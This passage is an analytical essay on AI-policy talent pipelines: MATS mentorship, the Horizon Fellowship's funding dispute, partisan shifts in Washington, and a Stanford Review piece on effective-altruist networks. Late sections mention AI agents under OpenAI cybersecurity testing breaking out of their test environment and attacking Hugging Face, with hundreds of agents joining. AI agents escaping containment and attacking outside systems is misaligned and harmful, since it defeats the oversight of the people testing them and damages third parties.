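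The mentor's reference comes last and is the least visible. MATS contacts referees only for some of the applicants who pass the first stage, and neither MATS nor Horizon publishes how much a reference counts or how often a lukewarm one leads to a rejection. MATS fellows can also apply to continue for another six to twelve months with ongoing mentorship, and about 80% of recent applicants for the extension succeeded. A three-month mentorship can therefore last over a year, and by then the mentor knows the fellow's work well enough to write a detailed reference. Fellows want a good reference, so some may keep their disagreements to themselves. It would be inexpensive to survey former fellows anonymously about whether they did this.

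### Evidence from law clerks and Wikipedia editors

American judges hire law clerks, usually recent graduates, who spend about a year researching and drafting under close supervision. *The Political Ideologies of Law Clerks* (Bonica, Chilton and colleagues, 2017) estimated clerks' politics from their political donations. Clerks leaned liberal overall, and judges tended to hire clerks whose politics resembled their own.

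The hiring pattern could carry over to MATS, where mentors rank the applicants to their own streams. Mentors needn't select for politics deliberately, since one who looks for "good judgement" may find it most easily in people who reason as she does. But lawyers often know a judge's politics and may apply accordingly, whereas an applicant to MATS usually knows only a mentor's employer and research interests. Donation records would also miss many people in AI governance, because they cover only donors, and foreigners without permanent residence in the US can't legally give to American campaigns.

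A later study by the same group, *Legal Rasputins?* (2019), examined whether clerks influence the Supreme Court justices they work for. Justices hire clerks well before they know which cases they will hear, so the researchers could compare a justice's votes in years with more liberal clerks and years with more conservative ones. Clerks had a modest effect on votes overall and a larger one in high-profile cases. If a junior clerk can influence a Supreme Court justice, a fellow who has worked in the Senate can probably change the mind of a mentor who hasn't. Neither study measured whether a year with a judge changes a clerk's politics, the closest parallel to the effect a mentor might have on a newcomer.

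Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2019), in *The wisdom of polarized crowds*, analysed millions of edits to Wikipedia articles on politics, social issues and science to test whether politically mixed groups produce better work. They estimated each editor's leaning from how much the editor contributed to liberal and conservative articles. Balanced groups of editors with strong opposing views produced better articles than one-sided groups. The difference was clearest for articles on politics but also appeared in science. The mixed groups had longer and more substantive debates on the articles' discussion pages and relied more on Wikipedia's rules to settle disputes.

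Nobody assigned those editors to articles at random, so some of the difference may come from the kind of article that attracts a mixed group. Fellowships also differ from Wikipedia, where editors can change each other's sentences under shared rules. A fellow's supervisor approves her project and may later recommend her for a job, so she may simply defer to the supervisor when they disagree.

The Wikipedia finding is also about people who work on the same text. If half of a programme's mentors are conservatives, half are progressives, and each fellow has one mentor, the roster is balanced but each paper has only one mentor's political perspective behind it. MATS had 120 fellows and 100 mentors in summer 2026, so most mentors could take only one or two fellows. Recruiting one conservative mentor would therefore give very few fellows a conservative supervisor. Asking that mentor to comment on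 ten other fellows' drafts would reach more people and more closely resemble the collaboration on Wikipedia.

### Shared background and skill

There is a good case for worrying less about mentors and fellows who share a background. They can start work sooner. If they meet for one hour a week over ten weeks, two hours spent explaining basic terms would use up a fifth of their meeting time. Fellows may also find it easier to admit that they are lost when they don't expect the mentor to misunderstand their motives. A mentor who knows the fellow's previous employer or university can better judge what her record means. These advantages could explain why programmes so often draw on their own alumni and staff, even if no one wants to keep others out.

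Skill may also matter more than politics, particularly in technical work. One of Baker's suggested projects is to verify that an AI model's parameters are in the part of a computer's memory where its user claims they are. A fellow working on that needs a mentor who understands hardware, whatever the mentor's views on taxation. Replacing a very good mentor with a mediocre one to balance a roster would hurt the fellow's work and might not help her make contacts, since poor mentors tend not to have influential friends who trust their recommendations.

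The argument is weaker when a project turns from facts to advice. Egan's fellows might investigate how much computing power Chinese companies rent from American cloud providers, which is mostly a factual question. They would then have to decide whether to recommend that the US government restrict these rentals, and that depends on how much weight they give to security, trade and the risk of provoking China. Two equally skilled mentors could agree on the facts and still push a fellow towards different recommendations.

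Shared background also helps only with what the mentor already knows. If Leah and her supervisor both came to policy through AI safety research, they will understand each other quickly, but neither may know how a Republican committee office works. She can still learn chip verification from the best engineer available, then ask someone who has worked for such a committee to read the finished draft. That review requires only an hour of a stranger's time and someone willing to introduce them.

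## The Horizon Fellowship and the dispute over who pays for policy staff

Research programmes rarely give newcomers a mentor who has worked in Congress. The Horizon Fellowship sends newcomers to work there, and the non-profit Horizon Institute for Public Service pays their salaries. Since 2023, critics have objected that much of the money comes from a philanthropic funder with strong opinions about AI.

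### How the fellowship began

Horizon co-founder Remco Zwetsloot had earlier recruited staff for the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. Many of the people he met there understood the technology but had never worked in policy. In an interview with The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), he said that it was often easier to hire policy people and teach them the basics of AI, and that he knew of few programmes that could train technical people in policy.

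Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) provided $2.9 million for a trial in 2022. Zwetsloot did not yet have a charity, so Horizon's founders started the fellowship as consultants to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy listed fifteen fellows in the first class, ten in AI and five in biosecurity. Ten of the fifteen went to think tanks, three to the executive branch and two to Congress. Horizon then became independent. By early 2026 it had placed more than 80 fellows and was preparing another 35, its largest class so far, according to a job advertisement from the Horizon Institute for Public Service.

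Applicants answer written questions, sit interviews and do a short paid work test. Fellows then take a mostly online course on who does what in Washington and how to write for policymakers. According to Binghamton University, the course ends with a weekend in the city, where fellows meet dozens of experts. Most fellows then receive offers from several hosts. They can spend one year at a think tank and one in government, in either order. Early fellows studied biotechnology research in Russia and ways to audit AI tools for equity, and one helped run the federal programme that gave out free COVID tests.

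In 2023 most fellows earned a base salary of $105,000, and Zwetsloot warned against paying so much that fellows would later refuse an ordinary government salary. Pay has since risen to $130,000, and Horizon has added a senior grade that starts at $190,000. A new programme, the AI Rapid Response Fellowship, sends experienced people to executive-branch offices that work on AI security. It pays $170,000 to $200,000 or more, and at least $250,000 to senior fellows, according to Ogar's *Horizon Institute for Public Service AI Rapid Response Fellowship 2026 (Funded)* (2026). Horizon also has a separate fellowship for the Genesis Mission, the Energy Department's project to use AI in science, according to Horizon's *Who's doing what on AI security in the US government?*. The higher salaries carry the risk that Zwetsloot described, though the Rapid Response Fellowship is meant to fill urgent vacancies,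 while the original fellowship is meant to start careers.

### Where the money comes from

Eleven grant-makers gave Horizon $30.1 million between 2022 and 2024, according to Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, which draws on tax filings. Good Ventures, the foundation of Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, gave 39% of this, $11.8 million, in 2023. The total may not include the 2022 seed money, because Open Philanthropy paid for the first class before Horizon could pay salaries itself.

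Another $14 million, or 46%, came from the National Philanthropic Trust and the Silicon Valley Community Foundation. Both manage donor-advised funds, which let donors recommend grants without having to be named in the filings. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether these donors share Moskovitz's and Tuna's concerns. The Chronicle of Philanthropy also named two smaller supporters, the Lonsdale Family Philanthropic Fund and the Maurice Amado Foundation.

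Horizon spent $4.2 million in 2023, according to Cause IQ's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*. At that rate, the Good Ventures grant alone would have lasted almost three years. Horizon had several donors by then, but without Good Ventures it would have had to shrink or raise a lot of new money.

### The criticism of 2023 and 2025

Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Open Philanthropy was funding more than a dozen AI fellows through Horizon. Three senators leading the work on AI legislation, one Democrat and two Republicans, each had a Horizon fellow. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that talk of human extinction would distract Congress from problems AI already causes, such as bias, misinformation and weaker privacy. She also worried about proposals to require a licence for work on advanced AI, because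 only a few large firms could meet the conditions.

The second article, the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*, appeared late in 2025 and focused on Horizon's ties to effective altruism. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Nolan and Forlini, 2026) reports that these ties became a greater liability when Trump officials began attacking the movement by name. The Examiner's main example was export controls, which many effective altruists support. Two fellows had worked on them, one at the House Foreign Affairs Committee and one at the Commerce Department. Senator Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, had also hosted a fellow and later introduced the GAIN AI Act, a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips.

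The critics feared different policies, but they all argued that Horizon's main funder has a definite view of AI and that the fellows share it, either because they are selected for it or because the people who apply already hold it. Once in government, the critics argued, the fellows move policy towards that view.

### The funder's view

Open Philanthropy's spokesperson, Mike Levine, acknowledged that the organisation had a view, but told Politico that it funded many people who did not particularly share "our concerns around catastrophic risks".

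That concern is harder to tie to a position on a particular bill. Politico traced the licensing proposal to a researcher at RAND, which had received Open Philanthropy grants, but he had told recipients that it was not a RAND report. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, publicly opposed licensing, although Politico counted Anthropic among the companies closest to Open Philanthropy. So people in the same circle disagreed about licensing, the policy that worried Raji most.

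The Daily Caller News Foundation reported that the funders, Moskovitz and Tuna, had given overwhelmingly to Democratic candidates and committees. The donations probably reflect their party preference, but that preference is weak evidence of their views on AI, since Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, had jointly proposed the licensing plan in the Senate.

The claim that "the funder" has a view fits the first class best, because one organisation paid for that class. Good Ventures provided well under half of the recorded money for later classes, and most of the rest came from funders whose views are unknown.

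### Who applies and who gets in

Zwetsloot told Politico Horizon does not screen applicants for belief in long-term AI risks, and Levine said Open Philanthropy had played no active part in choosing, training or placing fellows. But an Open Philanthropy document last updated in August 2022 said the fellowship would consider candidates who shared the funder's interest in global catastrophic risks. It also said the programme valued ideological diversity and did not expect any particular worldview. Horizon's web page on the fellowship no longer had the line about catastrophic risks when Politico checked.

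The document suggests that shared interests once counted in an applicant's favour, though someone can be interested in catastrophic risk and still believe that it is small. Zwetsloot has since told Schneider, in *Doing Big Things in Policy*, that Horizon selects for ambition and a motivation to serve the public.

Horizon could also end up with like-minded fellows without screening applicants for their views. Suppose that 2% of people with the right skills worry a great deal about an AI catastrophe, and that they are ten times as likely as the others to apply. They would make up about 17% of applicants, and a neutral selection would give them the same share of the class. These numbers are invented, but the mechanism is realistic. The EA Opportunities Board files its listing, *2026 Horizon Fellowship*, under global catastrophic risks, so its readers see the programme as a way to work on those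 risks.

The first class of fellows had varied backgrounds, according to their biographies. Three of the fifteen had worked at centres for research on existential or long-term risk, probably a much higher share than among technologists in general. Two had worked on bias or fairness in AI, the kind of problem that Raji feared Congress would neglect. Another had led a research team for H.R. McMaster, a retired general who was national security adviser in Trump's first term. These backgrounds do not establish what the fellows believed. The Examiner reported that some later fellows had published essays opposing apocalyptic arguments about AI and burdensome regulation. A person close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows' opinions on effective altruism varied widely.

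So Horizon probably attracts more people who worry about catastrophe than a random search for technologists would, but it does not admit only them.

### What fellows can change

Fellows do legislative work. Open Philanthropy wrote on its website that they would draft legislation and educate members of Congress. At least two attended a closed Senate forum on AI in September 2023 with the heads of the largest technology companies. Some stay on after their fellowships, including one whom the Senate Commerce Committee hired full-time.

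The offices say they remain in charge. A spokesperson for Senator Martin Heinrich told Politico the fellow always worked under senior staff, and one for Senator Todd Young said his office's fellow had little to do with AI policy. Blumenthal's office would not say whether its fellow was helping with the licensing plan. Any office would probably insist that the senator decides, so we can't learn much from these statements. Supervision also leaves room for influence. The law clerks discussed in the previous section work under Supreme Court justices and still seem to have a modest effect on their votes.

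The Examiner's example has a different weakness. National-security hawks also support export controls, so Banks may have wanted a chip bill before any fellow arrived, and may have taken a fellow to help with the subject. While the fellow was there, Banks's office also wrote joint letters about Nvidia's dealings with China with the office of Senator Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat. Banks's office did not answer when the newspaper asked whether the fellow had helped shape the bill.

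Because fellows turn down some offers, researchers could run a better test by comparing offices that got a fellow with similar offices that were turned down. All of them wanted a technologist, so the comparison would remove much of the difference in prior interest. If the two groups introduced similar AI bills over the next two years, the fellows probably had little effect on policy. If the host offices shifted their bills' focus towards catastrophic risk and the others did not, the critics would have a much stronger case.

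### The conflict-of-interest objection

Tim Stretton directs work on congressional oversight at the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group. He told Politico that fellows should not work on issues where their funder has specific policy interests, or draft laws that could benefit their backers. The Examiner printed the same quotation two years later, so it is not a separate objection.

The objection is that a private party with a stake in the law pays someone who helps to write it, and this holds whatever the fellows believe. We expect a judge to step aside when she owns shares in a company before the court, even without proof that the shares changed her mind. Likewise, Horizon would not answer the objection by showing that all its fellows were sceptical of AI risk. The arrangement is legal because the Intergovernmental Personnel Act of 1970 lets non-profits pay for such placements.

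The seriousness of the conflict depends on what the funder stands to gain. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a $30 million grant in 2017 and received no shares in return. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic's $124 million funding round in 2021 and promised to put any returns into his philanthropy. Levine called the idea of a financial motive "misguided". Moskovitz's promise means he would not profit personally, but his philanthropy would still have more to spend if a law made Anthropic more valuable.

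Stretton's rule would be drastic if Congress applied it to every policy interest. Horizon's AI fellows could not work on AI, the subject offices want them for. Many other programmes would have the same problem, since foundations tend to pay for expertise in subjects they have opinions about. A narrower rule would stop fellows from drafting a bill that their funder is lobbying for, or one that directly affects a company whose shares the funder owns. It would deal with the worst cases and still let fellows do most of their work.

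As a safeguard, Horizon has a policy of refusing money from donors who appear to want specific policy outcomes in return. That rules out an open bargain, but a donor can have an interest without mentioning it. David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where the fellows come from. In 2023 Zwetsloot did not say what share of Horizon's money came from Open Philanthropy, and Levine would not say how much it had spent after the first grant. Tax filings have since supplied some of this information, but they don't identify the people behind the donor-advised funds. Horizon could give host offices those names, at least for the largest gifts.

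Zwetsloot's best defence is the lack of alternatives. Fewer than 1% of new AI PhDs go into government, according to Founders Pledge's *Horizon Institute for Public Service*, an evaluation written for donors. An office without a technologist still has to understand AI bills, and company lobbyists are willing to explain them. Zwetsloot told Politico that government needs its own experts partly so that lobbyists don't overpower it, and that he hoped fellowships like his would one day be unnecessary. Congress could end the conflict by paying for such staff itself. Until it does, offices that turn fellows away may depend more on people with a larger financial interest.

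### Balance among hosts and balance among mentors

Horizon told the Examiner that it takes no policy positions, that its fellows and donors "span the ideological spectrum", and that host organisations decide what the fellows do. The only figures on party in the dispute come from the Examiner, which counted nine placements in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic ones. Fifteen fair coin tosses split at least that unevenly about 60% of the time, so the count is consistent with a programme that serves both parties equally.

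This is good evidence that officials of both parties trust Horizon enough to accept its fellows. It is slightly weaker than it looks, because the offices don't pay the fellows' salaries. An office shows more confidence if it later hires its fellow with its own money, so a count of those hires by party would be useful.

The figures don't show the fellows' politics, because the count of hosts would be the same if all fifteen were Democrats or all fifteen were Republicans. The figures also don't show who taught the fellows before they arrived or who advises them afterwards.

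| Group | What balance in it would show | Count by party |
|---|---|---|
| Congressional hosts | Both parties accept Horizon's fellows | 9 Republican, 6 Democratic |
| Fellows | People of different politics apply and get in | None found |
| Trainers and speakers | Fellows hear more than one side's account of Washington | None found |
| Career mentors | Newcomers can get introductions on both sides | None found |

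A change of president can shift the partisan balance of hosts without any change in the other groups. Everyone in the Rapid Response Fellowship goes to the executive branch, so its first fellows will work in a Republican administration. Counting them would make Horizon's hosts look much more Republican than in 2024, even if Horizon had recruited the same kind of people.

The staff who direct a fellow's work are also her mentors, so nine fellows had a Republican office to learn from. They were about a ninth of the roughly 80 fellows Horizon had placed by early 2026. For the others, any Republican mentor would have had to come from an agency, a think tank or Horizon's own network.

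That network matters most in the online Career Accelerator. According to the La Follette School, Horizon gives each participant a mentor chosen from its fellows, its alumni and other professionals it knows. Participants can also ask Horizon for up to $100,000 to support, for example, an unpaid policy job or a move to Washington. Because alumni become mentors, the make-up of the early classes affects the advice newcomers get. If the class of 2022 knew few Republicans, the people it mentors in 2026 may also meet few, however evenly Horizon now divides its placements.

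Horizon has made some effort to widen this circle. Founders Pledge describes its advisory board as bipartisan. Since 2025 Horizon has also run a three-day workshop with Samuel Hammond's employer, the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation (FAI). FAI advertised a joint reception where participants could meet the 2025 speakers. Forty-two people took part in 2025. Harvard University's *Horizon Institute for Public Service and the Foundation for American Innovation* (2026) reports that some of them now work at the White House science office, the Heritage Foundation and the American Enterprise Institute. Past participants have also joined both organisations' fellowships. The topics for 2026 include export controls and cybersecurity, but also jobs, free speech and the protection of children online, which had little place in the argument over existential risk.

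The workshop probably changes whom newcomers meet more than the number of host offices does, because people from two networks talk to the same group. But it lasts only three days. Participants receive the full list of speakers shortly before they arrive, and Horizon could publish it afterwards so others could see how mixed the speakers were.

### The comparison with TechCongress

When Politico asked about conflicts of interest, Zwetsloot and Levine both pointed out that other groups also pay for technology fellows in Congress, including TechCongress, which has made 140 placements. TechCongress's founder, Travis Moore, had worked for a Democratic House member for six years. He modelled the programme on one that brings health professionals to Capitol Hill with money from the Robert Wood Johnson Foundation.

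Moore made his career on one side of politics, but TechCongress has also attracted people from the other. Lars Erik Schonander came from FAI and spent his fellowship year with the Senate Small Business Committee under Joni Ernst, an Iowa Republican who now chairs it. According to Roll Call, he helped write proposals for renewing a federal programme that supports research by small companies. Victoria Houed, another fellow, worked in the Speaker's office and helped write an antitrust report on digital markets. Only a count like the Examiner's would show whether TechCongress divides its fellows between the parties as evenly as Horizon does.

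The two programmes are also less separate than Zwetsloot and Levine's answer implied. Horizon has given $240,000 to TechCongress and $150,000 to the American Association for the Advancement of Science, the other example they mentioned, according to Impala's *HORIZON INSTITUTE FOR PUBLIC SERVICE*. Some of the money behind these fellowships may therefore come from the same donors, and Stretton's objection would apply to that money too.

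Schonander had briefed congressional staff before his fellowship, and he told Roll Call it had felt odd to recommend policies without having worked on the Hill. Former fellows like him could bring the congressional experience that most mentors on the rosters lack.

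## The 2025 change of administration and the credibility of existing networks

The value of a mentor's government experience depends partly on who is in power. When Donald Trump replaced Joe Biden in January 2025, a mentor who had spent four years working with Biden's officials knew fewer people in government. The new officials might also associate her work history and vocabulary with the Democratic Party.

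### How contacts lose their value

A new president fills about 4,000 political posts, so a mentor whose best introductions were to appointees has to start again. Her knowledge of who does what also goes out of date. For example, she may have known which official ran each of the many tasks that Biden's 2023 executive order on AI gave agencies, but Trump rescinded the order soon after returning to office, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI*.

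Officials also leave between elections, and mentors with Republican contacts lost several of them in 2026. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser who helped shape Trump's AI action plan, was due to leave at the end of June (Constantin, 2026, *Trump's top AI adviser Sriram Krishnan is stepping down*). In July Chris Fall resigned as head of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's office for testing AI models. He had been there for three months and gave no public reason (Collins, 2026, *Trump's head of AI safety agency just resigned*).

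David Sacks, a venture capitalist who served as Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency, also left that year, though sources differ on the month. He said on 26 March that he was stepping down because his time as a special government employee had ended, according to Reuters' *White House AI czar David Sacks to step down*. People with that status may work only 130 days in any twelve months. CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* dates his departure to May. He may have announced it in March and left later.

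If a mentor knows ten officials and a third of those remaining leave each year, about three will be left after three years, even without an election. Former officials can still be useful. Sacks now co-chairs the president's council of science advisers and Krishnan planned to start an institution for AI policy, though neither can hire a fellow into the White House.

A mentor can meet new officials, but she can't change where she used to work and may not notice which of her words sound partisan. Senator Ted Cruz, a Texas Republican, gave an example of both problems before Trump took office.

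### The Cruz letter of November 2024

On 21 November 2024 Cruz wrote to Attorney General Merrick Garland about foreign influence on American AI policy. He was then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee and became its chairman in January 2025. He asked whether the British-based Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) should have registered under the Foreign Agents Registration Act (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). The Act requires people who do political work in the United States for a foreign "principal" to disclose it.

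Cruz presented GovAI's contacts with the American government as reasons for an investigation. GovAI had answered federal agencies' requests for comments on AI policy, spoken at a Senate forum, sent staff to lobby in Washington and joined a consortium run by the US AI Safety Institute. Draft federal guidance on the misuse of AI models cited its work several times. Under Biden, a GovAI researcher could have put most of these on a CV as evidence of being useful to policymakers.

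Cruz's legal argument had some basis. The law can treat a foreign organisation as a principal, GovAI's leaders were mainly in Britain, and Cruz noted that the exemption for academic work covers only people who do nothing political. But he offered no evidence that a foreign government had directed or paid for GovAI's advice. The closest he came was citing a conference that GovAI hosted with Britain's AI Safety Institute and some joint research. GovAI described itself as "strictly independent" and promised to co-operate with the authorities if required, according to Business Day's *US senator Ted Cruz demands probe into European influence* (2024).

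Cruz had less support for his claim that GovAI "seemingly focuses on left-wing social policy". His evidence was the institute's description of its own work, which mentioned unemployment and inequality among the risks of AI. Elsewhere in the letter, he put "risks" and "safety" in quotation marks and wrote that some technocrats and academics used them to mean disinformation, bias and environmental harm. His staff wrote in a Senate Commerce Committee press release, *Cruz Calls Out Potentially Illegal Foreign Influence on U.S. AI Policy* (2024), that Europeans were trying to "hamstring" American AI.

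A newcomer trained in 2023 would have used all these words without thinking of them as Democratic, but the new administration soon stopped using the most common one, "safety". In June 2025 the Commerce Department renamed its AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, though it kept testing models. A GovAI alumna applying to a Republican office that summer had two disadvantages unrelated to her research. The chairman of the Commerce Committee had accused her former employer of breaking the law, and her writing sample probably had "safety" in the title.

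### Sacks and the attack on Anthropic

In mid-2025 Sacks posted on X about the effective altruist donors who fund AI safety groups, much as Horizon's critics had done. That October he accused Anthropic's Jack Clark of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture here means getting the government to write rules that large companies can meet and small competitors can't.

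Critics accuse Anthropic's staff both of exaggerating the danger to sell more software and of belonging to a movement that fears an AI catastrophe. These criticisms conflict, because the first implies that the staff don't believe their own warnings and the second implies that they do. A company can also sincerely want a rule that helps its business, but its sincerity isn't evidence that the rule is good. Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, concluded that Clark and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, were not faking their fears. He also quoted Liron Shapira, a commentator on AI safety, who agreed that Anthropic's employees were worried and called the company hypocritical for building the technology anyway.

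The accusation easily extends to mentors who have worked at Anthropic or who share funders with its staff. An official who believes that Anthropic invented the danger has little reason to listen to someone who learned about it from Anthropic's employees.

### The Hugging Face incident and Jacob Coxon's resignation

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had just left Anthropic, warned that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". A few days later Amodei called for slower development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives agreed.

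David Shor, a Democratic pollster, found that the importance of AI to voters had grown as much in one week as in the previous year, and that 64% of voters thought it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. The newsletter thezvi, whose author has long argued for stronger AI safety measures, reproduced the results along with Shor's reply to a reader who asked where AI now ranked. Shor said it was 22nd of 39 issues, about level with crime.

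For mentors in the field, politicians' behaviour may have mattered more. Nate Soares, who has long warned of extinction from AI, told a reporter that he used to struggle to get lawmakers' attention. At one meeting in September, about six members of Congress came to ask questions such as "How much time do we have?" The Senate's homeland security committee then held a hearing on rogue AI, at which Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, showed a slide about Hugging Face. The witnesses included the president of METR, a non-profit that tests AI models. thezvi quoted an enthusiastic observer who thought that senators of both parties understood the danger, though a more sceptical observer might not have agreed.

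Cruz was by then negotiating a bill with Senate Majority Leader John Thune, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. The bill would give developers of the most advanced models a "duty of care" to prevent catastrophic risks, according to Reuters' *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Negotiators also wanted to let the government block the release of unsafe models, with a right of appeal to federal courts. In exchange, states would lose the power to enforce some of their laws on the same risks. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) added that the commerce secretary might be able to send government auditors to test products.

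Less than two years earlier, Cruz had complained about a conference on "risk thresholds" and about bureaucrats overseeing AI developers. He now said he wanted to address "catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats". He may have changed his mind about oversight, or he may always have objected mainly to rules on speech and bias. Either way, a newcomer could now use the phrase "catastrophic risk" in his office, though probably not "disinformation". His interest in the subject doesn't show that he trusts the people who first raised it.

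Trump said on 14 September that existing law already gave the government adequate tools. Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stalled by the end of the month. Cruz said he was frustrated, and both he and Klobuchar expected no committee action before the election.

### The midterms and a problem in both directions

Democrats won both chambers of Congress on 3 November 2026 (Colvin, Jalonick and Weissert, *Democrats win the US House and Senate*, Associated Press, 2026). AI was one of several issues. An exit poll cited in Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) found that 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. But the question combined fear of AI with anger about data centres, and voters who called this a major factor may have had others.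 The Straits Times' *Democrats seize Congress in sweeping midterm repudiation of Trump* attributes the result mainly to the war with Iran, the cost of living and anger at Trump.

From January 2027, an adviser will need the trust of both a Republican administration and a Democratic Congress. Mentors with Republican ties could now suffer the losses that mentors with Democratic ties suffered in 2025.

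| | January 2025 | January 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Contacts | Biden's appointees leave the agencies | Republicans lose their committee chairs, and many of their committee staff may lose their jobs |
| Past service | Work with Biden's AI bodies looks suspect to Republicans | Work on Trump's AI policy may look suspect to Democrats, who plan to investigate it |
| Vocabulary | "Disinformation" and "bias" sound Democratic | "Woke AI" and "AI dominance" sound like the Trump White House |

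The 2027 column is partly a forecast, because the new committees have not yet started work. Companies are already acting on similar forecasts. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Nvidia, the chipmaker whose chief executive had built a close relationship with Trump, has been looking for Democratic lobbyists. Democrats have promised to investigate ties between the White House and the technology industry, so a mentor who helped a company lobby Trump's officials may have to explain that work to a committee's new staff.

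Bipartisan work on bills can also break down. Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, wrote the FRONTIER Act, a bill on advanced AI models, with Jay Obernolte, a California Republican. She has been rewriting it and may now go ahead without him. Her draft would override only state laws weaker than the federal one. A fellow in Obernolte's office might have spent months on the earlier text, and the fellow's contacts in Trahan's office will be more useful if they last through the disagreement.

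Each party also still distrusts the other's reasons for restricting AI. Sacks told CBS News in September that the concern was "becoming a panic" and that an election season gave political actors a reason to amplify it. After the midterms he predicted that Democrats would create a federal department of AI and use it to build "a surveillance and censorship state", according to Freedom Bunker (2026), a partisan website. The same article reports that Trump's own Commerce Department cut off foreigners' access to two Anthropic models in June, which led the company to shut them down for everyone for about three weeks. So officials of both parties have been willing to stop a model's release.

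Democrats still need Republican votes. Lau and colleagues count 56 Democrats in the Senate and at least 259 in the House. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to get past a filibuster, so four Republican senators would have to join. To override a veto by Trump, Democrats would need eleven Republican senators and up to 31 Republicans in the House. An adviser whom only Democrats trust could help write a bill but would do little to get it enacted.

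Such majorities have some basis. In November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill with provisions to protect electricity customers from the cost of data centres. The Republican Speaker of the House and the Democratic leader both supported using the annual defence bill to limit chip exports. The Washington Examiner's reading of export controls as a sign of effective altruist influence is harder to defend now that both parties' leaders want them. A House caucus on AI safety has two Democratic co-chairs and one Republican, Nathaniel Moran of Texas. Cruz, who will lose his chairmanship in January, told the Associated Press that he hoped for "common ground on addressing catastrophic risk".

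### The Stanford Review's map of a network

In October 2026 The Stanford Review, a conservative student newspaper, accused effective altruists of a "premeditated effort" to win public support for a government-mandated slowdown of AI. It traced people and organisations to the movement through their donors, former employers, political donations and EA Forum accounts. Much of this information is public, and anyone can search it in an afternoon.

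One of their chains of inference connects two of the main events through Encode AI, an advocacy group. Encode supported *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of 28 July in which about 1,300 employees of AI companies, by the Review's count, asked the government to slow the automation of AI development. Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, was also one of the first people to repost Coxon's warning on X.

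The chain begins with Encode's funding. According to the Review, Encode discloses funding from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Future of Life Institute, both founded and led by Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Review is wrong about the institute, which Tallinn founded with several others, including the physicist Max Tegmark, its president for many years. But Tallinn has been a major figure in both organisations, so it is fair to call them connected.

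The next step is to infer shared belief from shared funding. Funders usually give to groups they agree with, so Encode's staff probably share Tallinn's view that advanced AI could be very dangerous. As with Horizon, we can't tell from the money whether they agree with him about a particular bill. Sacks has invested in SpaceX, according to CBS News, yet he opposed the slowdown that Elon Musk, who runs SpaceX, had endorsed. If that investment didn't produce agreement about AI, a grant may not either. The article also calls several people effective altruists without quoting any of them as saying so.

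The writers then turn from belief to coordination, and they are right that the open letter was coordinated. The letter credited two non-profits, Encode and Guidelight AI Standards, with organisational support. The groups helped AI company employees make and sign a joint statement. Political campaigns of every kind do this, and the public credit makes it hard to call the help secret.

The link to Coxon is much weaker than the earlier ones. The Review reports that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with him eighteen minutes before he posted his thread, and that Calvin and two others reposted the thread within fifteen minutes. Coxon's account was less than a week old and had no followers. If these timings are right, Coxon planned his announcement with at least one newspaper, as people who resign in public often do. Calvin may have known about it beforehand, or he may have read the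 interview and searched for Coxon's name.

Suppose Calvin was certain to repost within fifteen minutes if he had known in advance, and had a one-in-three chance of doing so if he had only seen the interview. The quick repost would then triple the odds that he knew. If the odds started at one to four (20%), they would rise to three to four (about 43%). These numbers are invented, but they illustrate how a suspiciously quick repost can still leave it unclear whether he knew. And if Calvin did know, he may only have agreed to share a friend's or ally's post.

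The Review does not support its final conclusion, that there was a premeditated campaign. A plan to exploit the Hugging Face incident could not have begun before the incident, which OpenAI's own agents caused, and the Review cites no document or witness showing that anyone made such a plan afterward. Advocates who had wanted a slowdown for years saw an event that supported their case and used it. Their opponents would do the same if a regulation drove an AI company abroad.

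Some of the surrounding facts also need correction. The Review says over 1,200 agents colluded in the escape, but METR found in its August 2026 investigation that about 700 of some 1,200 agents joined the attack. The Review also presents the AI Kill Switch Act, a House bill that followed the incident, as the work of Ted Lieu, a California Democrat. It leaves out Moran, the Republican who, according to Freedom Bunker, filed the bill with him. Readers who knew about Moran might find it harder to see the bill as the product of one movement. The Review also says Lieu and Obernolte received donations from Anthropic. Companies can't give directly to federal candidates, so such figures normally combine money from employees and political action committees.

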